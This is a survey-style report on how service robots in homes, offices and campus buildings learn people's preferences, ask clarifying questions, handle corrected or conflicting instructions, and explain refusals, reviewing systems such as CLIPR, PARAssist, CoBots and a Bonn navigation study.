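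CLIPR can also ask more questions later if a second process, called the critic, detects a drop in the robot's accuracy. In the main tests, the critic intervened when accuracy in the latest batch of requests fell more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far. With an average of 85 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 points, it would intervene at 70 per cent but not at 75. The critic can then examine the failures, ask the person a question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the requests it has handled since the last change.

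This arrangement has two weaknesses. The critic looks for a drop in accuracy, so it doesn't step in when a robot gets things wrong at a steady rate, unless it has fewer than two batches to compare. The critic also needs to know which of the robot's choices were right. The simulated tests had those answers on file, but in an office someone would have to tell the robot, and reporting on every drink could be more work than answering a few questions.

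A sample exchange in the paper's appendix also shows a case where the robot should have asked. The person's rules forbid hot drinks at any time and caffeine after lunch. At three in the afternoon, she asks for a drink, and the choices are hot coffee, iced tea and cola, which all normally contain caffeine. The sample reply chooses the iced tea, describes it as "non-caffeinated style" and gives its confidence as nine out of ten. CLIPR has to pick from the list, so it can't reply that nothing on it fits her rules.

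### How well CLIPR worked

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of requests and averaged the results over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Another language model simulated the person.

In the preference cases from AmbiK, the robot had to choose a kitchen object or action. In Housekeep, it had to choose one of eight places for an object, and in Mobile Manipulation, an item to fetch, such as one of several sodas. CLIPR had the highest accuracy on Mobile Manipulation and, narrowly, on Housekeep. On AmbiK, it matched a method that had seen the correct answers to its examples. It beat GATE on all three tests. Both methods interview the person, but GATE keeps the transcript while CLIPR writes rules, so the comparison suggests that the rules themselves help.

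Each test used one invented preference profile, and Hyk and Saisubramanian say they didn't test whether these profiles resemble real people's preferences. In AmbiK, different annotators chose different answers for the same kind of object, so the researchers replaced those answers with one set of 57 rules. In Housekeep, the "person" prefers whatever place annotators most often accepted for each type of object, so she is an average of many people.

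The researchers also started CLIPR with no rules, or with the opposite of the right ones. In both cases, later feedback made it significantly more accurate on all three tests, so it can recover from a failed first conversation if that feedback is honest. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR's check still let through eight of the 33 proposed rule changes.

CLIPR needed up to 94 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, which learns from feedback after each decision, though the paper elsewhere gives the reduction as up to 96 per cent. Some of the reduction probably comes from processing ten requests in one call, which a robot that gets one request at a time couldn't do. Neither figure measures how often the person was interrupted.

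Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on 55 written scenarios. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five questions at the start. The table compares the results with those from a simulated user on the same scenarios.

| Method | Familiar kinds of request: people | Familiar: simulated user | New kinds of request: people | New: simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 97.6% |
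| GATE | 69.5% | 100% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 73–75% | 80.5% | 92.7% |

CLIPR was significantly more accurate than both GATE and CIPHER on familiar requests, but on new ones it was significantly more accurate only than CIPHER. Participants reported less effort and frustration with CLIPR, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. All three methods did worse with people than with the simulated user. GATE dropped from a perfect score to 69.5 per cent, perhaps partly because the simulated interviews were longer. The simulated user was easier to serve than a person because it answered every question from a fixed profile, and testing with it ranked the wrong method first on familiar requests.

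### Watching what a person does for herself

A robot may be able to narrow down a vague request before it asks a question. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) had a robot compare the tasks a person does herself with those she leaves to the robot. If she loads low shelves but asks the robot to reach high ones, "help me with the laundry" may mean fetching something from the top of the dryer.

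In the domestic version, a vision-language model rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as bending down, grip strength and memory. A simple classifier uses these ratings to estimate how likely she is to want help with a new task. When she makes a vague request, the model lists possible tasks and scores how relevant each is to the situation and to what she has been doing. The robot multiplies each task's relevance score by her estimated preference for help with it. Suppose fetching a shirt from the top of the dryer scores 0.7 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, while pressing the start button scores 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.63 and 0.27, so the robot offers to fetch the shirt.

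Aliasghari and Nejat tested this on videos of someone who consistently avoided reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. The table shows how often at least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted that pattern and helped start the washing machine, when the vision-language model had more time to reason and when it had less.

| What the person avoided | More reasoning: successes in 10 trials | Average delay | Less reasoning: successes in 10 trials | Average delay |
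|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching high | 9 | 76 s | 8 | 24 s |
| Bending down | 10 | 56 s | 10 | 22 s |
| Heavy lifting | 10 | 62 s | 7 | 20 s |

Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in seven of ten reaching trials and six of ten lifting trials, so using the person's habits improved the guesses. But the robot took about a minute to produce its best suggestions. If it had asked "With what?", someone standing at a washing machine could have answered in a few seconds.

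The researchers also tried PARAssist on a physical robot at a university reception desk. In both scenarios, two classrooms needed for an exam were unexpectedly occupied, and the receptionist asked the robot to make an announcement without naming a room. When she had been delegating long walks, the robot chose the distant classroom. When she had been delegating questions about the timetable, it chose the room that needed a schedule update. Both choices matched her recent habits, but the kinds of tasks she prefers to delegate are weak evidence about which room she meant. PARAssist does ask her to confirm before it acts, so after a wrong guess she should only have to say no and wait, and the robot should not interrupt the wrong class.

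Members of the research group played the receptionist, the students and the instructor. Aliasghari and Nejat leave user studies to future work, including any check against what people meant.

### Asking too often or guessing wrong

A test of when a robot should ask needs to count both wrong guesses and interruptions, because a robot can avoid wrong guesses by asking about everything, or avoid interruptions by never asking. Ma and colleagues scored only the final result and told raters not to penalize inefficiency, so 20 rounds of questions could score as well as two. PARAssist's tests scored the suggestions and timed the delay, but did not measure the burden on the person.

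APRICOT's tests measured both how many questions it asked and how often it got preferences right, so we can estimate when asking is worthwhile. Compared with asking nothing, asking an average of 2.15 questions raised the share of correct preferences by 23 percentage points. Asking was therefore worthwhile if one wrong preference would bother the person at least as much as about nine questions. For the language model that ran the whole conversation, the figure is about 190. Nine questions may be reasonable to avoid a badly packed fridge, but 190 is far too many. However, a language model played the person, so the tests did not measure how much the questions would annoy real people.

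AmbiK also covers both errors, because it marks when a robot should ask and when it shouldn't, but it treats all unnecessary questions within a category alike. BALI includes a penalty for interruptions, which its developers have to set. The CLIPR study comes closest to measuring both errors with real people, since it recorded accuracy, effort and frustration. But it reported them on separate scales and didn't measure how many extra questions participants would answer to avoid one wrong drink.

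## What has been tested in offices, lecture halls and other shared buildings?

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots and the University of Texas at Austin's BWIBots were running errands in university buildings years before most of the methods described so far existed. Both had to interpret people's requests, but very little of that work involved inferring preferences.

### Running errands on campus

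*Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) includes a 2015 paper on the CoBots, four robots that had driven themselves more than 1,000 km through the university's office buildings over three years. People could use a website, the robot's touchscreen or speech to send a CoBot to a room, have it deliver a message or an object, or ask it to escort a visitor. The software treated every request as a pick-up and a delivery, and a scheduler divided the jobs among the robots. People specified the places and times, so the robots had little to infer about what they wanted.

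In one two-week trial, a single CoBot was available on four floors for two hours each weekday. More than 100 people registered to use it.

| Task | Requests | Requests that involved the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a message | 56 | 20 |
| Go to a room | 52 | 22 |
| Transport an object | 29 | 22 |
| Escort a visitor | 3 | 2 |

The robot completed the 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, or about four minutes each. People used it to carry printouts, USB sticks, snacks, drinks and money they owed each other. The researchers measured how long the tasks took, but not whether the robot did them the way people wanted.

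The CoBots did take account of one kind of preference, how people feel about being interrupted. They had no hands, so they needed someone to press the lift buttons. User studies confirmed that a robot should first ask someone who is already at the lift. If nobody is there, it should consider how far a helper would have to walk, whether she is likely to be busy and how recently it last asked her. Planning around these factors saved an average of four minutes per task compared with waiting at the lift. When a robot passed a closed door, the scheduler also tried to postpone deliveries to that room until the occupant was likely to be back. But the 2015 paper mentions learning people's preferences about the service itself only as current and future work.

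*BWIBots* (Khandelwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a shopping robot that had to identify the item, room and person in a request, such as coffee for Alice in office 1. Its speech recognition was unreliable, so it asked questions such as "Is this delivery for Alice?" until it was sure enough to go. Its programmers had set a starting probability of 0.8 that a morning request was for coffee, and the same probability that a delivery was going to the person's own workplace. In one example, the robot identified the request after three questions, compared with at least six if it had not had these assumptions.

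The 0.8 probability for coffee describes people in general, so it is less accurate for people with different habits. Suppose the only choices are coffee and a sandwich, and the robot hears the right word three times out of four (an invented figure). If someone asks for a sandwich and the robot hears "sandwich", Bayes' rule still gives coffee a probability of 0.57, so the robot would have to ask. Someone who has a sandwich every morning would get the same question every morning until somebody changed the 0.8.

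A second BWIBot system learned new words through conversation. When told to "bring some java to Alice", it could ask what to bring and learn from the answer that "java" means coffee. Khandelwal and colleagues report that it came to understand commands faster as it learned. The robot learns which drink the speaker means, but nothing about how she wants it delivered. The 20 people who tested the system were assigned their tasks, so they had no preferences of their own for it to discover.

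### Ordering coffee by app

Newer office robots mostly avoid having to infer what people want by asking them to fill in the details. In May 2026, Hyundai introduced a robot called DAL-e Delivery at its headquarters in Seoul. According to AMCHAM Korea's *Members' News*, employees order drinks on a mobile app, and the robot takes up to 16 at a time from the first-floor café to a pick-up zone on each floor, where it recognizes faces to check who is collecting each drink. Hyundai Motor Group describes the robot as delivering coffee directly to an employee, but stopping at a pick-up zone makes its job much easier, because it never has to decide whether to carry a cup over someone's laptop or interrupt their call. For delivering 16 coffees at once, this may well be better than guessing.

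*삼성전자는 커피, 현대차는 순찰…사옥에 출근한 로봇들* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, also describes coffee or delivery robots at Samsung, LG and Doosan. The companies use their own offices as test sites and collect operating data and employees' reactions before selling to outside customers. The robots have plenty of contact with people, but none of these accounts describes a robot learning what a particular employee prefers.

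Three recent studies with coffee robots also had other aims. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) ran a public café robot every weekday for three weeks to compare two appeals for donations and two styles of conversation. The robot either made small talk or spoke only when a customer greeted it, raised something relevant to the task or clearly addressed it. People disagree about how much a robot should talk, but the researchers switched styles about every two days, so the style a customer got depended on the date. In *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Hastie and colleagues (2026) put a robot barista in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England, for five weeks to test whether giving it a story to tell would keep residents engaged, but practical problems disrupted the study and became the subject of the paper. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied people's reactions to a coffee robot's errors. Its system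 could use a language model to hold a conversation, but the researchers left that part switched off.

*OfficeMate* (Pan, Tabatabaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, in an open-plan office at the University of Melbourne. The robot could hand out snacks, guide visitors and lead breathing exercises. GPT-4 handled the conversation, but the robot chose its actions by matching trigger words to a preset list. Seven students and staff tried it and then gave interviews of about ten minutes on what they thought of having a robot in their office.

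Some participants worried about noise, or about the robot telling jokes at the wrong moment. Several found its movements hard to predict, which made them feel less safe, and two thought it moved too slowly. One participant made both complaints, so changing the speed alone wouldn't have satisfied that person. Privacy was another concern, and one participant asked, "Is this information coming back to my boss?" Seven people are too few to show how common these views are, but they raised matters of speed, timing and noise that an ordering app doesn't cover.

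### Turning a remark into four weights

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, a study from Bonn published in March 2026, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues let a person say in her own words how a robot should drive, including how fast it should move and how close it should come to people. Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, planned for a robot to learn only from explicit corrections such as "No, robot do X", because a new instruction might be either a correction or the next task. They reported no results.

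The Bonn system has four stages. The table shows what each stage does with an invented remark, "Give people more room when you bring the coffee."

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| A vision-language model describes the scene | Office, bright, people present, laptop about 1 m away |
| A language model updates the standing rules | New rule: "In the office, when people are present, keep as far from them as possible" |
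| A second language model sets the weights | Efficiency 0.4, distance from objects 0.5, distance from people 0.9, speed 0.4 |
| A trained policy drives the robot | Forward speed and turning speed, updated continuously |

In the first stage, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives a picture from the robot's camera. It lists the objects and their approximate distances, indicates whether anyone is present, classifies the room and the lighting, and adds a short summary.

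The language model in the second stage receives this description, the person's remark and the rules already in memory. It can add, modify or delete rules. If she later says that a metre is enough in the corridor, it should modify the rule about keeping away from people. If she says any distance is fine, it should delete the rule and write a new one. Each rule is stored in ordinary language with an explanation, so people can read and change it.

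The system also has two baseline objectives, to reach the destination and to avoid collisions. The language model should reject any preference that conflicts with them, so at this stage they work as hard constraints. The policy that drives the robot, however, learned to avoid collisions from rewards during training. This makes collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The third stage produces four numbers between 0 and 1:

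λ = (λ_efficiency, λ_objects, λ_people, λ_speed).

These numbers serve the same purpose as the weights θ in the earlier examples, but the language model proposes them directly after reading the rules that apply to the scene. The robot doesn't infer them from choices, and there is no model of how reliably a person chooses.

In the last stage, the policy takes these weights as input along with the robot's sensor readings. It was trained with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises by trial and error with different weightings of its objectives. The robot can therefore change how it drives as soon as the weights change, without further training.

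To check the third stage, the researchers chose the right weights by hand for 27 scenes, using only 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared them with the language models' answers. The models' accuracy varied widely. Mistral Large 2.1 had the lowest average error, 0.10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest, 0.44. Gemini's error for distance from people was 0.81 out of a possible 1. The averages don't quite match the errors reported for the separate weights, but the ranking is the same either way. The test measures agreement with the researchers' reading of each remark, which may not be what the person had in mind.

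### Driving in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket

Sethuraman and colleagues then tried the whole system on a Toyota HSR, a wheeled service robot, in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. In each place, the robot drove from a fixed start to a fixed goal five times with no preference and five times with each of two requests. The table gives averages. Its last column is the path length divided by the speed, so it is approximate.

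| Place | Request | Speed | Distance from people | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | None | 0.23 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.82 m | 12 s |
| | Keep away from people | 0.17 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.66 m | 16 s |
| | Go slowly near people | 0.09 m/s | 1.07 m | 2.83 m | 31 s |
| Kitchen | None | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 14 s |
| | Keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 43 s |
| | Take the shortest route | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 33 s |
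| Supermarket | None | 0.20 m/s | 0.94 m | 2.31 m | 12 s |
| | Keep away from people | 0.12 m/s | 1.23 m | 3.28 m | 27 s |
| | Keep away from glass bottles | 0.19 m/s | No one present | 2.59 m | 14 s |

Every request changed the behaviour it was meant to change. In the office, the robot stayed an average of 24 cm farther from people when asked to give them more room, and its speed fell by more than half when it was asked to go slowly. In the supermarket, its distance from the bottles rose from 0.94 m to 1.06 m, a smaller change that the researchers attribute to the lack of space between the shelves. The results varied little between runs, so the system seems consistent, at least on the same few metres of floor.

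The requests also had side effects. In the kitchen, asking for the shortest route made the path 9 per cent shorter but cut the robot's speed from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s, so the trip took more than twice as long. Someone who asks a robot to bring her coffee by the shortest route presumably wants it sooner. Asking for more distance from people slowed the robot in all three places, which only some people might welcome.

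Sethuraman and colleagues don't explain the slow kitchen runs or give all four weights for each run, so it isn't clear which stage caused them. The language model may have lowered the speed because a person was nearby, or the policy may slow down whenever certain weights are high. These faults would need different repairs. A person could spot the language model's fault by reading the weights and the explanation, but the policy's fault would show up only in how the robot drives.

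### Nineteen seconds to react

On the robot, describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules took 5.9 and setting the weights took 3.3. If the stages run one after another, a new remark takes about 19 seconds to affect the robot's driving. In the office, the trip took only about 12 seconds when there was no preference, so at that speed the robot would arrive before it could act on a remark made on the way.

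Rules already in memory avoid the middle delay, but the robot still needs about 13 seconds to describe a new scene and set new weights. At 0.23 m/s, it travels 3 m in that time. The delay doesn't hold up the policy's control of the robot, which keeps steering around obstacles. But if someone sits down beside the route just after the camera takes its picture, the robot may pass her before it applies her rule about extra room.

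The first stage also misses many objects. In a test on 70 photographs of indoor scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the room correctly 98.6 per cent of the time but found only 53.6 per cent of the labelled objects. A larger model, Pixtral Large, found 54.2 per cent but took about four times as long, so the researchers chose Gemini. If the robot has a rule about laptops and the vision model misses the laptop, the robot can't apply the rule. The overall figure doesn't show how often the model misses laptops or people, since some objects are much easier to see than others. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the model might also report a person who isn't there, or miss one who is, and that either error could change the robot's behaviour unexpectedly. They describe the results as a snapshot, and newer vision models would probably do better.

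### What 24 people rated

The 24 people in the user study looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described how they would want a robot to move through them. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2.1 each turned the descriptions into rules and weights. The participants rated the results on a seven-point scale, but never saw the robot drive according to their preferences.

| What participants rated | Mistral Large 2.1 | GPT-4o |
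|---|---|---|
| How easy the rules were to interpret | 6.35 | 6.08 |
| How easy the explanations were to understand | 5.88 | 5.29 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though both models did well. People's ratings did not differ significantly for the later step, in which the models picked out the relevant rules and explained the weights. So people generally found that the system wrote down their wishes clearly. They might have been less satisfied if they had asked for the shortest route and then watched the robot cross the kitchen very slowly.

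The researchers also told participants what to have preferences about, namely the route, the speed, the distance from people, and the distance from obstacles. These match the system's four weights, so the study couldn't show how often people want something the system has no weight for, such as silence.

It also didn't test how widely a rule should apply. If a remark doesn't mention a situation, the language model fills one in from the camera's description. "Keep away from me", said in a brightly lit kitchen, could therefore become a rule for brightly lit kitchens. That rule would be too narrow, the opposite of the mistake FLEX might make with the phone. The list of room types includes only rooms in a home (kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom), and the model has to describe anything else in its own words.

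A stored rule records the room, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present, but not who asked for it, which may be the most serious omission for a shared building. One person's request for more space would also apply to her colleagues. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences could cause trouble, and think that when preferences conflict the robot should consult the user instead of letting the language model decide alone.

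### No trial in a lecture hall

A search found no trials in lecture halls, classrooms or meeting rooms in which a robot inferred how people there wanted an errand done. The offices in Xu and colleagues' planning test were simulated. University robots that work with students tend to be tutors. One of them, *Teachy Mini* (2026), can adapt to a learner, but a count of its behaviour found 86 cases of addressing learners by name and only five of adjusting its teaching style to their preferences. Knowing how a student likes to be taught also wouldn't help a robot decide when to walk past her to deliver handouts.

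The closest test to a classroom trial is the staged reception-desk trial of PARAssist, in which Aliasghari and Nejat had a robot work out which classroom an announcement was for. The system listened to the receptionist's conversations and rated each task on four demands: walking, and remembering the school's supplies, timetable and policies. Anything over 10 m counted as a long walk. But the system did not learn what people in the classroom wanted, such as whether the robot should wait for a pause before speaking. It also relied on recording everyday conversations, which could worry people like the OfficeMate participant who wondered what would be reported to the boss.

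The Bonn office runs don't show how well the system would work in a lecture hall. They covered about 3 m of floor, and the requests concerned only distance and speed. In a lecture hall, people might care more about whether the robot is noisy, blocks the screen or distracts the speaker. The Bonn system has no weight for any of these, so if a lecturer asked it to be quieter, it could only drive more slowly or keep further away.

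## What happens when one person's instructions accumulate or contradict one another?

A robot that works for the same person all term accumulates instructions, and eventually some of them conflict. Layered instructions are instructions the robot has to read together, such as a standing rule, an exception to it and a later correction. In the invented example below, a course organiser uses a robot to distribute handouts, and today he has a guest lecturer.

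| When | Source | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot's first day | The university | Keep exits clear |
| Start of term | The organiser | "Leave the handouts on the front desk" |
| Today, before the lecture | The organiser | "Hand them out at the door" |
| Today, as the lecture starts | The organiser | "Not while she is speaking" |

The robot is standing in the doorway with half the stack left when the organiser whispers the last instruction.

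### Which instruction wins?

When instructions conflict, the robot could follow the latest one, the most specific one (the one covering the fewest situations), or the one from whoever has the most authority.

| Conflict | Recency | Specificity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk or door? | Door | Door | No answer, because he gave both instructions |
| Carry on or wait? | Wait | Wait | No answer, for the same reason |
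| Stand in the doorway or keep it clear? | Stand in it | Stand in it | Keep it clear |

Recency and specificity agree here only because each instruction was narrower than the one before. Suppose the organiser had asked on Monday for Thursday's handouts to go out at the door, then said on Tuesday, "From now on, put them on the side table." On Thursday, the robot would use the side table if it followed the most recent instruction and the doorway if it followed the most specific one. Authority rules out the doorway but doesn't settle whether to use the side table or a spot beside the door.

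It can also be hard to tell which of two instructions is more specific. The exit rule is broader than a request about one lecture because it applies every day, but narrower because it concerns only exits. One instruction is clearly more specific than another only if every situation it covers also falls under the other.

It seems best to combine these rules. The robot should treat the exit rule as a hard constraint and discard any plan that breaks it. It should then look for a plan that satisfies all the other instructions, because finding the right place to stand resolves many apparent conflicts. If there is no such plan, the robot should give narrower instructions priority over wider ones, and later instructions priority over earlier ones of the same width. In the example, the robot can move to a spot beside the door, wait, and give out the rest as people leave, which overrides only the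 standing rule, and only for today.

Even this plan might disappoint the organiser. Half the audience would sit through the lecture without a handout, and he may only have wanted the robot to be quieter. The robot could ask him, but not aloud during the lecture.

### Four ways to change an instruction

Deciding what to do now doesn't settle what the robot should remember. That depends on what kind of change the organiser was making.

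| Kind of change | Example | What the robot should do with its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | "Hand them out at the door today" | Keep the standing rule and store the exception with an end date |
| Refinement | "Not while she is speaking" | Keep the request and attach a condition to it |
| Replacement | "From now on, hand them out at the door" | Retire the old rule and store the new one |
| Slip of the tongue | "Leave them on the back desk. Sorry, the front desk" | Discard the mistaken words |

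If the organiser wanted the robot to go to the door instead of the front desk just once, but the robot treats this as a permanent change, it will go to the door again next week. If he meant the change to be permanent and the robot treats it as a one-time exception, it will return to the front desk and he will have to repeat the instruction every week. If he misspoke and the robot assumes he meant what he said, it will learn a preference he never had.

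The distinction also matters for a robot that infers weights from behaviour. After a replacement, the robot should stop relying on evidence about the old preference. After a refinement, the earlier evidence is still valid but applies to fewer situations. An exception is evidence only about similar days, and a slip is hardly evidence about the person's preferences at all.

Often the words alone don't show whether a person is making an exception, replacing an earlier instruction or correcting a slip. "Actually, the door" could be any of the three. The Bonn navigation system deletes rules that a new remark contradicts, which is right only for replacements. Its developers think a robot should consult the user about conflicting preferences. FLEX and CLIPR both recovered from mistaken requests or rules, but neither system's tests measured whether the robot could tell a slip from a change of mind.

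### Keeping requirements apart from preferences

The exit rule and the organiser's dislike of interruptions differ in kind, and a single score can hide the difference. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for each student who gets a handout, loses 30 points for interrupting the lecturer, and can't hand them out without interrupting. With 20 students, it scores highest by giving out nothing, but with 40 it scores highest by interrupting her, so whether it does its job at all depends on the size of the audience.

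*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates what a task requires from what a person prefers. It uses a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The task's requirements make up the goal, which every plan must reach. Preferences are soft constraints, which the person would like the plan to meet but will give up if they take too much effort or conflict with something else. The robot uses them only to choose among plans that reach the goal.

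Someone still has to decide which requirements go into the goal. Narcomey and colleagues assume that the robot's designers know these requirements beforehand, which is reasonable for exits. But "Not while she is speaking" could be a firm condition or a mild wish, and the planner can't determine which.

Their simulated robot set a table in a kitchen. It had to learn three types of preference:

- whether the person wanted cupboards and other containers open or closed at the end
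- how many of them the robot should operate
- in what order it should do the parts of the job

One person's preferences can conflict. If all the cupboards start open, someone who wants them closed but also wants the robot to touch as few as possible can't have both. The researchers avoided deciding which preference mattered more by treating all three as equally important. They also assumed that preferences stay the same over time.

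The robot showed a simulated person ten pairs of behaviours and recorded which of each pair the person preferred, if either. A neural network then predicted all three preferences from the answers. The researchers compared it with a method that picked at random among the preferences consistent with every answer. The table shows how often each method got all three right. A lower β means less reliable choices.

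| Reliability of the person's answers | Random pick among consistent preferences | Network trained on perfect answers | Network trained on slightly unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 72% | 68% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 63% | 65% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 17% | 22% |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 17% |

The simple method does best with perfect answers but fails badly when people make mistakes, since one wrong answer can rule out the true preference. At β = 1, a person facing two behaviours whose costs differ by 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If all ten choices were like that, the person would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting every one right. A single mistake can likewise mislead a robot that assumes the person meant every layered instruction exactly.

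Training on slightly unreliable answers helped, but even the best network was wrong almost four times out of five at β = 1, which Narcomey and colleagues describe as typical. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which row of the table best matches real people.

### Correcting a robot that has already started

*Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Tufts University for robots whose users correct their own instructions. If someone says, "Pick up a box from the white table," and then, "Pick up a box from the blue table," the robot should pick up both boxes. If the second instruction starts with "Actually", the robot should pick up only the box from the blue table.

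The system looks for 11 expressions that often signal a correction, including "no", "sorry", "wait", "I mean" and "actually". It also checks that the new sentence resembles the previous instruction, so that "Wait for me to give you the block" doesn't count as a correction. It then works out which part to change. After "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk", the words "Actually, use the Beta desk" contain a location, so the robot replaces the location and keeps the block.

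Replacing one part of an instruction isn't always enough. Thierauf and colleagues give the example of "Use the hammer on the screw," followed by "Actually, use the screwdriver." A robot that changed only the tool would hit the screw with a screwdriver. In the lecture hall, "Not while she is speaking" contains none of the 11 expressions and adds a condition instead of replacing anything, so the system would probably miss it.

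If the robot has already changed something, it compares the current state with the new goal and undoes whatever conflicts. In one demonstration, a robot arm was assembling a meal of soda, fries and chicken. It had put the soda on the plate when the operator asked for a different meal, so it took the soda off before starting again. In another, the operator asked for fries instead of grapes when only the peanut butter was on the plate. Both versions of the meal included peanut butter, so the arm left it there.

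This works for things that a robot can put back, but it can't mend something it has broken or unsay something it has said. Some effects are also better left in place, even if the robot could reverse them. If the organiser said, "Actually, leave them on the front desk," a robot that applied the method literally might try to take the handouts back from the students.

When a person corrects an instruction during teaching, the system treats the original instruction as a slip. One person teaching the robot to retrieve a block named the wrong desk and then corrected himself, and the robot stored the procedure without the mistaken step. Thierauf and colleagues leave open what the robot should learn if the correction also means undoing something it has already done.

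They demonstrated the system on two robots but didn't report how often it failed. In an online survey, they gave 30 people the same instructions, and 997 of the 1,080 choices (92 per cent) matched the system's. Agreement fell to 79 per cent for relative movements, such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead," where the system undid the first movement before making the second. These figures show how often people interpreted a correction as the system did when it had a perfect description of the scene, not how often a robot listening to speech would succeed.

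### How often language models misread an interruption

Language models don't need a list of correction words, but they still have difficulty handling interruptions. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues tested this at Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (2026). Four of the researchers typed instructions to a virtual robot doing household tasks. The robot paused after every action so they could interrupt, for example by telling it to wash a dirty cup before continuing to make the coffee.

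The language models had to turn each of 484 remarks into a list of actions. They received the remark, the robot's current plan, the objects under discussion and ten similar examples. The table gives the share of answers that didn't exactly match the correct list.

| When the person spoke | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | 42.5% | 38.4% |
| After the robot had finished a plan | 25.8% | 28.7% |
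| After a plan had ended in failure | 21.6% | 40.5% |
| After the robot proposed a plan but before it acted | 32.0% | 58.0% |
| During a plan, after a successful action | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| During a plan, after a failed action | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| *All remarks* | *32.8%* | *38.7%* |

Both models got half of the interruptions wrong when everything had been going well, and more than half when an action had just failed. In one example from the data collection, the robot was holding an egg when the person said, "actually take it to the pot." GPT-4.1, an older model, made a new plan that began with picking up the egg.

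These error rates probably overstate the practical problem. An answer counted as wrong if it named a different potato from the one in the answer key, even if either would do. GPT-5-mini failed to match the key 11.8 per cent of the time even when its prompt included the test question with the answer. The last two categories also had fewer than 40 interruptions each.

The comparison between categories may also be unfair. The researchers checked the answers for all of these interruptions by hand. For most other remarks, they counted as correct the answer that GPT-4.1 had proposed and the person had accepted, which could have made those remarks easier for a related model.

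The models made fewer errors when they could write "continue" to mean the unfinished part of the old plan and ordinary software filled in the actions. When they had to write out everything themselves, GPT-5-mini's error rate for interruptions after a successful action rose from 50.0 to 76.3 per cent, and Qwen's from 50.0 to 78.9 per cent. For a refinement such as "wash the cup first", it therefore seems better to keep the old plan in a reliable record and have the language model work out only the change.

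The researchers chose small models because a robot has to interpret every remark quickly. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes but might take longer, and responding late to "Not while she is speaking" is also a failure.

### When the robot can't do as it was told

Sometimes the robot understands an instruction but can't or shouldn't follow it as stated. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) list five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. If the robot refuses, it can explain which condition the instruction didn't meet. The replies in the table are invented.

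| Condition | Possible reply if the instruction fails it |
|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | "I don't know how to staple handouts." |
| It is physically able to do it | "I can't reach the top shelf." |
| It can do it now, given its other goals | "I'm bringing the microphone. I can start in two minutes." |
| Its role obliges it to do it | "I'm on duty in this hall, so I can't follow you to your office." |
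| Doing it would break no rule or norm | "I can't stand in the doorway, because the exit has to stay clear. I can stand beside it." |

A useful refusal gives the person enough information to change the request. Briggs and colleagues illustrate this by rewriting an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot gets stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the need to protect itself. In their version, the robot reports volcanic activity in the area, and the man who sent it names other places to look.

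They also warn against phrasing a refusal as a question when the action is clearly wrong. In earlier experiments, a robot that only asked for clarification about an unacceptable request could have a bad influence on the person and bystanders, perhaps by suggesting that the action was acceptable. By that reasoning, "Shall I block the exit?" is a worse reply than the one in the table.

Refusals affect what people ask for. In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one that the robot had just built. The robot knocked down the other towers but protested when participants chose the red one, and it gave in after repeated requests. Nearly everyone who had other towers left turned to those instead. Between about a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests.

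Later versions with a less humanlike robot or with text instead of speech had a similar effect. But the red tower was only a stack of cans, and the participants were entitled to have it knocked down. An organiser might also give up on a reasonable request if the robot objected too readily.

### Remembering past instructions

By the end of term, the robot may have hundreds of instructions in memory and has to find the few that apply. Kwon, Choi and colleagues studied this problem in simulated homes with a test called MEMENTO, described in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025). A simulated robot first received full instructions that included personal information, such as which cup was the person's favourite or which objects made up her "remote work setup". Later it received the same task as a shorter request, which it could understand only by using what it had learned.

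The robot's memory held each earlier instruction with a full record of the robot's reasoning, actions and observations. For each new request, the system gave the language model the five most similar memories and made sure that these included the ones the model needed.
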